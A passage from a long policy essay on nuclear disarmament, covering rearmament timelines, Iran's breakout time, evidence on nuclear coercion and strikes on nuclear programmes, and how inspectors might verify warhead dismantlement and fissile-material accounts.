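The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had difficulties, though it admitted that the retirements had made the job harder. The Center argued that bad planning had done at least as much damage as the loss of trained staff. The GAO's dates support this, since the plant opened about a year late and the first warhead was a year late too. With better management, relearning the process might have fit within the original schedule, but it would still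 have taken the NNSA about two years. A government rebuilding from zero could avoid the problem by choosing a weapon that did not need Fogbank.

### Trusting a weapon nobody has tested

An untested rebuilt weapon might still deter a rival, because the rival could not be sure it would fail. The state that built it would need more confidence to rely on it in an attack, but would not necessarily need a full test. The United States had never tested the design of the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima in 1945. A former nuclear power would also have the records of its old tests, which a newcomer would lack.

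If a disarmed state insisted on testing its new weapon, preparing the test might take longer than building the weapon. Ritchie cites the American government's 2017 estimates of six to ten months for a simple test with the usual rules waived, two to three years for a fully instrumented one, and five years for a test to develop a new capability. A 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory cast doubt on whether the country could meet its own timelines. The test teams had dispersed since the last American test in 1992, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A former Los Alamos official said that the whole process would have to be reinvented.

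### What Iran's "breakout time" measured

Published breakout times for Iran have been far shorter than any of these, because they usually count only the time needed to produce the material. Analysts estimate how soon Iran could have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, given the uranium it has already enriched and the capacity of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. They generally assume that Iran has decided to go ahead and that its plants run smoothly.

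Before the nuclear agreement of 2015, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough material for a nuclear weapon in two to three months. The agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that Iran could make the material in less than two weeks, but would need several more months to make the weapon itself. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken also estimated one or two weeks for the material. But CNN reported in June 2025 that American intelligence thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target.

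These estimates are compatible because they measure the time to different endpoints. Suppose P is six months and F is three. With a breakout time of 12 months, the first weapon takes 15 months. Cutting the breakout time to half a month reduces the total only to nine months, because the work no longer has to wait for the material. A 96 per cent cut in breakout time therefore shortens the time to a weapon by 40 per cent.

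Japan shows the limits of this measure even more clearly. It has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, over 1,000 significant quantities, so its breakout time in this sense is close to zero, but nobody thinks it could build a bomb within a day.

Measuring the material separately is still useful because inspectors visit the enrichment plants, while later work can go on in smaller buildings that they may not know about. A short breakout time therefore means that other governments may have little time to act before inspectors lose track of the material. Breakout time is a better measure of this response window than of the time to a weapon. Even the response window became hard to calculate for Iran after American and Israeli attacks damaged its plants and inspectors could no longer account for its uranium.

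### After decades without weapons

The longer a state went without nuclear weapons, the fewer people it would have who had built one. In the late 1990s about 60 per cent of the weapon designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65, according to Ford. Forty years after abolition, hardly anyone with direct experience would still be working. Ritchie distinguishes "weak decline", in which production stops but the people, plants and records remain, from "strong decline", in which these have gone and a government can no longer simply reassemble them. The American capacity to test nuclear weapons moved a long way from weak towards strong decline in about 30 years, even though official policy was to keep it ready.

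Civil technology may speed up rebuilding. Modern centrifuge plants are much smaller and use far less electricity than the wartime enrichment plants, and more countries may own them in future. Newer nuclear states could buy equipment that the first ones had to invent, although Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that Iraq still needed time to learn how to use what it bought. Better computers and machine tools might also make up for some of the lost experience.

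In the first table, the former nuclear power with hidden material finished nine months before the one without. If lost skills add 12 months to P for both, each needs 17 months, and the hidden material no longer gives a lead. If the state with hidden material had also kept its engineers in practice, it would still need only five months, a year less than the other. An industrial state that never had the bomb might acquire an enrichment plant that cut M from 48 months to six. Its total would fall from 54 months to 24, not far above the 17 months needed by a former nuclear power that had lost its skills.

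Rebuilding would probably be fastest in the first years after abolition, while former weapons staff were still available and hidden material was most useful. Relations among the great powers would probably also be best in those years. By the time relations soured, rebuilding might take longer than a crisis would last. This weakens Schelling's scenario of a race to rearm within days or weeks, provided that governments let their old skills lapse. Virtual arsenals would keep rebuilding fast for as long as states maintained them.

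## Whether a short nuclear lead wins, and whether latent capability invites attack

However fast a state could rebuild its nuclear weapons, it would gain little from racing unless finishing first gave it an advantage. Schelling assumed that the first few weapons would bring victory or submission, and that governments would attack a rival's means of building them rather than wait. Historical evidence bears on both assumptions, but none of it comes from a disarmed world.

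### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States was the only nuclear-armed state from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about fifty times as long as the 30-day lead in the earlier example. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan and blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal during the blockade, but they had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade after an airlift kept the city supplied. Fear of the bomb may have kept him from shooting at the transport aircraft, though this is hard to show. Schelling's winner would first try to stop rival bomb projects, but the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet one.

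One reason is that the United States had so few weapons. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, all stored in pieces. A team of some 40 men needed about two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender by itself. If they were right, the handful of weapons at the start of a rearmament race would be far too few to defeat a large country by destroying its cities.

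However, American leaders had reasons for restraint that a government in Schelling's race would lack. They knew little about where the Soviet plants were, and their intelligence services thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government in the middle of a war, with a 30-day lead and years of inspection reports on its rival's plants, would be under much greater pressure to strike. The American monopoly is therefore good evidence that a few bombs do not automatically make a rival submit, but weaker evidence about whether their owner would try to use them.

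### The surrender of Japan

The end of the war with Japan seems to support Schelling's argument better. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan offered to surrender on 10 August. But the Soviet Union had also declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria a few hours later.

Ward Wilson, an American writer on nuclear weapons, argued in "The Winning Weapon?" (2007) that the Soviet invasion was decisive in Japan's surrender. Japan's war council did not meet to discuss surrender in the three days after Hiroshima, but it met within hours of the invasion, before it knew about Nagasaki. American bombers had already burned more than 60 Japanese cities, and Japan had not surrendered. The invasion ended Japan's hope that Moscow would mediate and gave the Japanese army a second great power to fight. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa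 had also given the Soviet entry more weight than the bombs.

Other historians, including Sadao Asada and Richard Frank, think the bomb mattered more. The emperor told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet invasion, that the war had to end, and his surrender broadcast mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb". Wilson answers that the bomb gave Japan's leaders an honourable excuse. A message to the armed forces two days after the broadcast gave the Soviet entry as the reason instead. Even after both shocks, the council was split three against three, and the emperor had to decide. The two shocks came so close together that probably no one can know what either would have done alone.

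Bollfrass uses Wilson's work to argue against Schelling. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, he says, but destroying cities has never won a war, and a few of them would be of little use against armies. His example is the American Civil War, which ended when the Union had surrounded the Confederate armies, not when it burned Atlanta or captured Richmond. This is a fair objection to the idea that a country could rule the world with a handful of weapons. But Schelling's winner could aim at the few plants and laboratories its rival needed to catch up, and would not need to burn cities or rule the world.

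Japan was also close to defeat, with its navy sunk and its ports under blockade, so its surrender is weak evidence of what a country that still has a good chance of winning would do. Its leaders did not know how many more bombs to expect. The next one would not have been ready for about a week after Nagasaki, but the war minister told his colleagues that the Americans might have a hundred, a figure that a captured pilot had made up. A state that had just finished its first three weapons could exploit similar uncertainty, unless its rival knew from inspection records how much material the state could have obtained.

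### Nuclear threats since 1945

Most states that have tried to exploit nuclear weapons since then have done so without exploding them. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 "compellent" military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat demands that the target change the status quo (*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book), while a deterrent threat demands only that the target not do something. The demand that a rival stop rearming and admit inspectors would be compellent.

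Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states' demands were no more likely to succeed than those of other states, even after allowing for the possibility that nuclear states choose different disputes. In the raw figures nuclear states did worse, succeeding in roughly a fifth of their attempts against about a third for the rest. In Trager, Beardsley and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-15* (2019), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald counts this among the "stunning" findings of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book. Most of these states did not mention their nuclear weapons when they made their demands, so the book's chapter *Standoffs* also considers the common view that the weapons give their owner leverage without an explicit threat.

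Their explanation is that a military threat works best when the challenger could simply take what it wants, or could punish the target with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poor tools of conquest because they ruin what they hit, and using them would do the challenger serious political damage. The point about conquest is weaker in a world without nuclear weapons, because the state leading a race to rearm would want its rival's factories out of action, and nuclear weapons can do that if the state knows where the factories are.

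Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable view of nuclear coercion in the same journal issue. The Washington think tank CNAS (2014) describes the two studies as among the most widely discussed of their kind. Kroenig's "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve" covers 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which yield 52 observations because he counts each state in each opposing pair. States with the larger arsenal got their way in just over half of their cases, and states with the smaller one in about one in six. He reasons that a crisis is a contest in running risks, and that the state with less to lose from a nuclear war can run more of them. The sample is small, and the observations are not independent, because several come from the same crisis.

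The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, so he has no case of a state with a few weapons facing a state with none. Sechser and Fuhrmann have many such cases, which makes their study more relevant here. But their nuclear states could usually wait, because the target was not about to build its own bomb, whereas the winner of Schelling's rearmament race would know its advantage was temporary.

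Judging nuclear weapons by how often threats succeed can also miss their effect, because a state may demand more once it has them. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons demands concessions worth 10 and gets them one time in three. Once it has the bomb, it demands concessions worth 30 and still gets them one time in three. Its success rate has not changed, but its average gain has risen from 3.3 to 10. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a similar point to explain why conventional military strength did not seem to matter in their data either. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva accepts this explanation but argues that they overlooked its implication for their own result on nuclear weapons. If the data cannot show an effect of conventional strength, then finding no effect of nuclear weapons in the same data is only weak evidence that there is none.

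Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of the debate have neglected this kind of selection. When a crisis develops slowly, a government that expects to lose can back out early, so the governments that remain are well matched and their arsenals do not predict who will win. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to back out, so nuclear strength should matter more. They examined every nuclear compellent threat since 1945 and studied two cases in detail, Japan in 1945 and the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969.

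If they are right, it matters a great deal whether a breakout is secret. A government that revealed ten finished weapons without warning would be making a surprise threat, and the poor average record of nuclear coercion would do little to reassure its rival. In an open race, both governments would have weeks or months to reach a compromise or disperse their factories.

*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also finds that nuclear superiority has a limited role, mainly helping states that are the target of coercion, have weak conventional forces and hold a large nuclear lead over the challenger. Even these states tend to threaten escalation only as a last resort. In a world without nuclear weapons, a country would fit this description if it were losing a conventional war and had just finished its first bombs. It might be able to stop an invasion,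 but that is a much smaller gain than disarming its enemy.

On balance, the evidence suggests that Schelling overestimated the prize for winning, at least in an open race. If being left behind means a loss of 8 instead of 20, and the other numbers in the assurance game stay the same, the tipping point rises from 6 to 20 per cent.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Schelling's second assumption has a firmer basis. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times between 1941 and the early 2010s when somebody targeted nuclear facilities or material in a state without nuclear weapons. The table lists some of them and adds the 2025 attack on Iran.

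| Target | Attacker | Already fighting each other? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant in occupied Norway, 1943 | Allied air forces | Yes | A delay of a few months |
| Osiraq reactor, Iraq, 1980 | Iran | Yes | Minor damage |
| Osiraq reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No | Reactor destroyed |
| Bushehr power plant, Iran, from 1984 | Iraq | Yes | Damage of varying severity |
| Many sites in Iraq, 1991 | United States | Yes | Some plants badly damaged, others missed or unknown to the attacker |
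| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | No | Reactor wrecked before it began operating |
| Enrichment plants in Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | No | Three plants destroyed or badly damaged |

Most of the earlier attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons, which fits Schelling's scenario of rearmament in wartime. Governments also considered or planned several attacks that they never carried out. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967, and President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test.

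In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps used statistics to study why some nuclear programmes became targets while many others were never threatened. Their data cover every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past violence was nearly three times its standard error. Fox and colleagues got the same figure when they reran the original data and code in 2020, which confirms the calculation but does not test the theory on new cases.

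The study found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers, but Fuhrmann's own survey of cases suggests that it sometimes does. American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they feared the military consequences, and India spared Kahuta partly because it expected international condemnation. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb al Kibar because he feared "severe blowback". One possible explanation is that the data include plans as well as attacks, and fear of the consequences may stop governments from carrying out an attack without stopping them from planning one.

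If the pattern held in a world without nuclear weapons, the danger would vary widely between pairs of states. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, whereas Russia and the United States have never fought a major war against each other. Nobody has bombed the enrichment plants of Germany, the Netherlands or Japan. The number of sites matters too. Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria, but a former nuclear power could have many plants, some of them buried.

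Destroying a reactor does not always end a programme. After the Israeli raid in 1981, Iraq began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium, and analysts still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. Syria, by contrast, bulldozed what was left of its reactor at al Kibar and is not known to have tried again.

### Iran since June 2025

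The attack on Iran is the largest test so far. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites (Business Standard, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*, 2026). The attack seems to have stopped work for 16 months, at least at the known plants.

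The attack may not have destroyed the material. Beforehand, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors have not been able to check since. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites Grossi's earlier warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

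The strikes also did not settle the dispute. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second war, in which they killed Iran's supreme leader and hit nuclear sites again. President Trump said one of the main reasons was to stop an Iranian bomb, although he had said the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the programme. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum that required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The United States later resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the agreement's terms on the Strait of Hormuz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait and the United States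 was still blockading Iranian ports. Trump said that day that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

Schelling imagined the winner of a race demanding that its rival admit inspectors. Iran has refused to admit them for well over a year since two much stronger states bombed it, one with a large nuclear arsenal and the other widely believed to have one. AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war has permanently ended. He also suspected that the inspections were meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Schelling had the same worry that inspectors would show an attacker where to aim, but Iran's government is raising it after an attack.

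Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025, so its latent capability and its enemies' suspicions were enough to bring on an attack. This supports Schelling's second assumption, with the important reservation that the attackers' own arsenals were never at risk from Iran. In a world without nuclear weapons, an attacker would need its own laboratories and factories for any race to rearm that followed, and its victim could fire missiles at them. Iraq tried this against Dimona in 1991 with Scud missiles, which missed by a wide margin, but many states now have far more accurate ones. A government facing such missiles might leave its rival's plants alone, or it might try to destroy the missiles and the plants together.

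### Whether latent capability also protects

Virtual arsenals would look safer if the ability to build a bomb deterred attacks as well as provoking them. Fuhrmann's book *Influence Without Arms* (2024) combines statistics with case studies of countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not. In such studies, latent capability usually means having plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which about 30 countries have had at some time. Fuhrmann concludes that latent capability can strengthen deterrence and give a country more influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. Which effect is stronger depends on the conditions discussed earlier.

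Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were more sceptical in "The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency" (2017). They compared latent states with others and found few of the security benefits associated with actual weapons, while the capability could bring unwelcome pressure from abroad. The disagreement is partly about measurement. A country with an enrichment plant tends to be richer and better armed than one without, and it may have built the plant because it already felt threatened. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure.

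Neither result transfers easily to a world without nuclear weapons. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have American protection, so their enrichment plants may contribute little to their safety from attack. Their capability also gives them influence partly because the nuclear powers want to keep other states from getting the bomb. In a disarmed world there would be no American nuclear guarantee, and a state's main rivals would have the same capability. The statistics compare states that can build a bomb with states that cannot, whereas the stability of a disarmed world would depend on how states that can all build one treat each other.

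### India and Pakistan in 1990

The closest historical case is a crisis between India and Pakistan in the spring of 1990. India had tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan had been enriching uranium for years. Each could probably have readied a few weapons within days or weeks, but neither had declared an arsenal. An uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir, which India accused Pakistan of supporting, led both countries to move troops. In May, President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to Islamabad and Delhi to urge restraint, and the crisis soon eased.

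The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1993 that Pakistan had put nuclear-armed aircraft on alert and that the two countries had come close to nuclear war. American diplomats who had served in the region during the crisis denied that there was good evidence for this. The political scientist Devin Hagerty argued that each government avoided war because it knew the other might be able to assemble and use a bomb. If so, latent capability can calm a real crisis, and the first state to come close to a weapon does not always strike.

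Sceptics doubt that either government intended to fight. If neither did, there was nothing to deter. It is also unclear how close Pakistan's weapons were to being assembled. In October 1990 Bush stopped certifying to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, a certification American law required before Pakistan could receive most aid. The case may therefore be closer to two very small arsenals than to two virtual ones. The United States could also watch both armies by satellite and send a mediator whom both sides would receive. If the rivals in a disarmed world were the United States and China, there might be nobody able to do the same.

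India and Pakistan had taken one precaution that others could copy. In December 1988, after the plans to attack Kahuta, they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities. Schelling expected rivals in a world without nuclear weapons to keep lists of each other's sites as targets, whereas India and Pakistan disclose their own sites under a promise that they won't be attacked. The agreement has no means of checking that the lists are complete, so each country must trust the other.

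## Whether inspectors could find hidden warheads and material

Under a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, inspectors would have to check the kind of lists that India and Pakistan take on trust. They would have to confirm that each object a state hands over is a real warhead and that the state then dismantles it, which specialists call the correctness of a declaration. They would also have to confirm that the state has kept nothing back, which is called completeness. Scientists have made real progress on correctness, but this does little for completeness, because a state could dismantle a thousand warheads in front of inspectors and keep ten more in a mine.

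### Recognising a warhead without looking inside

Inspectors have had little practice with warheads. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that American and Soviet negotiators mainly wanted to prevent a surprise attack, so they limited missiles, submarines and bombers. They mostly ignored warheads in storage because nobody could use those in a first strike. If countries agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons, warheads in storage would be the main concern.

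A cheating state could hand over a dummy and keep the real warhead. The easiest way to detect the dummy would be to X-ray the object or record its full radiation spectrum, but either could reveal a warhead's design. The owner would refuse, and the NPT would also forbid it to help inspectors from other countries learn how to build a bomb. Scientists have therefore looked for tests that show whether an object is a warhead without revealing anything else about it.

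In the attribute method, both sides agree on a few properties that any warhead of a certain kind must have. For a plutonium weapon, these might be the presence of plutonium, its weapons quality, and a mass above an agreed minimum. Detectors measure the object, a computer compares the results with the agreed limits, and the inspectors see only a green or red light for each property. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system between 1996 and 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. They had covered only plutonium when governments lost interest, and they never settled how inspectors could be sure that the equipment was genuine.

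The agreed minimum creates a loophole. Suppose it is 2 kilograms of plutonium and the real warheads contain 4. A state could put 2.1 kilograms into each of 1,000 dummies, pass every test and keep 1.9 tonnes, enough for 475 warheads. These numbers are invented, but any minimum well below the true amount would allow the same kind of cheating, while a minimum close to it would reveal roughly how much plutonium the warheads contain, which is secret.

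The template method closes most of this loophole. Inspectors record the radiation pattern of one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, then check that every other warhead of that type has the same pattern. A dummy with half the plutonium would fail. But the template is secret, so both sides have to guard it, and inspectors need a separate one for each type of warhead. To get a genuine warhead for the template, they could choose one at random from a missile on duty, since a government is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies.

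Both methods rely on an information barrier, equipment that receives secret measurements and outputs only a yes or no. The warhead's owner must be certain that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be certain that nobody has rigged it to output a yes. Each side has reason to distrust a device that the other built or had unsupervised access to. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argue that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and may reduce overall confidence in a treaty. They looked for a test that never records the secret information.

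### A test that records no secrets

Their idea comes from cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace such proofs to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. The version for warheads compares a test item with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine:

1. Out of the inspectors' sight, the owner prepares two identical sets of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The owner loads each set with bubbles in the pattern of a photographic negative, with few bubbles where the reference item would let many neutrons through and many where it would let few through.
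2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind which item.
3. A neutron source shines through both items, which adds the positive image to the negative.
4. The inspectors count the bubbles. If the items are identical, every detector has the same total and the picture is blank.

Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented a simulation in which the total was 5,000 bubbles at each point. Where the reference item lets 2,000 neutrons through, the owner loads 3,000 bubbles in advance. An identical test item brings the total to 5,000, but one that lets 2,400 through brings it to 5,400. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is about √5,000, or 71, so an excess of 400 is very unlikely to be chance.

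The owner of a dummy might prepare one set of detectors to match it, but this works only if the inspectors happen to put that set behind the dummy. The owner therefore has a one in two chance of passing each round and a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent, of passing five. Glaser and Goldston give the inspectors' confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. An honest owner reveals nothing unless it loads the detectors incorrectly, in which case the picture will not be blank and may give away part of the design.

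Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), published in Nature, used calculations to test the idea on objects with material removed. The method could distinguish them from the intact object very well. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues then built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Its detectors could confirm that two arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors have no electronics, so neither side has to worry about hidden software. A real warhead would be a harder test because it emits its own neutrons and its owner would impose strict safety rules. Like ordinary templates, the method shows only that two objects match, not that the reference is a weapon.

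### What happened when people tried it

Even a perfect test of a warhead is useful only if inspectors know that the object they tested is the one workers later take apart, and that none of its plutonium is secretly removed. They therefore need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where the warhead and its parts have been. They can seal containers, film rooms and check everyone for radiation on the way out. They cannot watch the dismantling because they would see the warhead's design, so in practice they search the room beforehand, wait outside, and search it again afterwards.

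In a project that ran from 2007 to 2015, Britain and Norway were among the first to work out how a country with nuclear weapons and one without could verify the dismantling of warheads together. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power, British experts playing the inspectors, and a cobalt source standing in for a weapon. They also designed an information barrier jointly, so that neither had to trust equipment the other had built alone. The United States and Sweden joined them in a partnership that held further exercises until 2019.

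A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, has met since 2014 and includes more than two dozen countries. France and Germany have run two exercises for it, known as NuDiVe, at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) describes the one held in September 2019, which concentrated on procedures. The evaluators complained that the seals took a lot of time and recommended more flexibility in how the teams carried out the inspection.

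The organisers followed this advice in April 2022. Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes how experts from 11 countries acted out the dismantling of one warhead in a fictional state called Ipindovia, which had promised to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. A radioactive source that imitated about 50 grams of plutonium stood in for the warhead. The inspectors scanned the dismantling room with a gamma camera and used a system from the Sandia laboratory to compare the warhead's radiation with a template. After the hosts pretended to take the warhead apart, the inspectors were to seal the container of nuclear material immediately, in the same room.

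A host suggested moving the container to an equipment room to seal it, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their leader. Nobody had searched that room for hidden material or ways out. Only one inspector, among several hosts, stood by the unsealed container. One of the two cameras in the room then stopped working, the terminal for the electronic seal failed, and technicians brought in a replacement that nobody had checked. Nobody had scanned the cart under the container. On the last day the inspectors announced that they could not rule out that material had gone missing.

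The hosts were confident that nobody could have diverted any material, and they asked the treaty's commission to review the incident. The evaluators blamed poor preparation, since the pandemic had kept the teams from meeting beforehand and several participants were new to the subject. Better training would surely have helped, but the exercise shows how a friendly atmosphere, a faulty camera and a few minutes of improvisation can leave suspicions unresolved even when a warhead is dismantled honestly. Real inspectors would also have to repeat the procedure hundreds or thousands of times. At one warhead a week, a single site would need almost ten years to dismantle Ipindovia's 500 warheads.

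Confirming that a place contains no nuclear weapons is easier, because there is no weapon design to protect. Open Nuclear Network's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* describes how the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested this in March 2023 at a former air defence site in Switzerland. The inspectors' instruments confirmed that an empty container was empty. They also detected an anomaly in one that held depleted uranium, according to UNIDIR (2023). Satellites photographed the site several times during the day to test whether they could monitor a lockdown. Such inspections could show that a missile base no longer had warheads, but not where the warheads had gone.

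Recent research on verification has had no disarmament talks to inform. In a 2025 UNIDIR report, summarised in *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig suggest that a state could voluntarily prove its compliance to the world by publishing its procedure, making its data public and perhaps inviting independent observers. Mayhew and colleagues based part of their 2026 study on a workshop in which 25 diplomats, officers and officials practised negotiating warhead inspections. A UN group of scientific and technical experts should begin work on disarmament verification in 2027.

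### Why the accounts never balance

Inspectors searching at random would have very little chance of finding warheads or material that a state had not declared. If a country had 10,000 buildings in which it might keep a few warheads, and inspectors could check 100 of them each year, they would have a 1 per cent chance of finding the right one in any year and about a 40 per cent chance over 50 years. The country could also move the warheads. Radiation detectors work only at close range. In 1989 American scientists detected a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser by placing their instrument on the missile's launch tube. A detector on a Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from the same warhead from tens of metres away, but a few metres of earth or water would have blocked them.

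Inspectors would therefore start from the state's accounts. They would work out how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it had ever made, subtract what it had used up or thrown away, and compare the result with what they could measure. Any gap is called the inventory difference. The United States has published an unusually full account of its plutonium, the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012). The table uses its figures, which run to September 2009.

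| | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired since 1944 | 111.7 |
| Exploded, decayed, consumed, discarded or sent elsewhere | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Amount that should exist | 97.8 |
| Amount in the inventory | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.4 |

The missing 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 300 weapons at 8 kilograms each, the IAEA's significant quantity, or 600 at 4 kilograms, which is closer to what an experienced designer would need. The gap is almost certainly an accounting error rather than a theft or a secret reserve. Until about 1970, workers had poor instruments for measuring plutonium, especially in waste, and some plutonium stuck to pipes and machinery. An earlier official account put the gap at 2.8 tonnes. It fell by 0.4 tonnes, or 50 significant quantities, when crews cleaning out old plants recovered material at Rocky Flats and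 Hanford, the main American plutonium production site.

Most of the rest is probably in the waste. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the plants' records show 7.8 tonnes going to waste, but estimates based on the waste itself come to 9.7 tonnes. If the larger figure is right, it explains 1.9 of the missing 2.4 tonnes. But it may also be wrong. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium wastes from the US nuclear weapons complex* used data on the waste to estimate that American weapons plants had discarded about 12.7 tonnes by 2009. Using that figure would turn the 2.4-tonne deficit into a 2.5-tonne surplus, which would mean that American reactors had made more plutonium than was recorded.

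An inventory difference is therefore not evidence of diversion, and even a small one doesn't rule it out. A state hiding a stock could record some good plutonium as waste or slightly understate its production, and its accounts would look much like the honest American ones. The United States kept its records for 65 years under one government and chose to publish them. Other countries' records may be worse, and foreign inspectors would have to decide whether they were genuine.

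*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. A 1 per cent error in these weapons figures would be 11 tonnes of uranium and 1.4 tonnes of plutonium, or about 400 significant quantities of uranium (at 90 per cent uranium-235) and 175 of plutonium. The American gap alone is three-quarters as large as Britain's whole stock of plutonium available for weapons, which IPFM estimates at 3.2 tonnes.

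Inspectors see very little of this material today. Less than 8 tonnes of the highly enriched uranium is under international safeguards. So is less than a third of the plutonium, even counting Russian material that the United States has the right to monitor. The trend is also discouraging. China stopped reporting its civil plutonium after 2016. The United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025, and in October Russia formally left the agreement that required each country to dispose of 34 tonnes.

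Verification has had one large success, the Megatons to Megawatts programme, in which Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. American monitors used documents, measurements and continuous recording at the plants to track the material as it changed form. They could be confident about the uranium they were shown, but they had no right to ask how much Russia had left.

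### Reading old reactors

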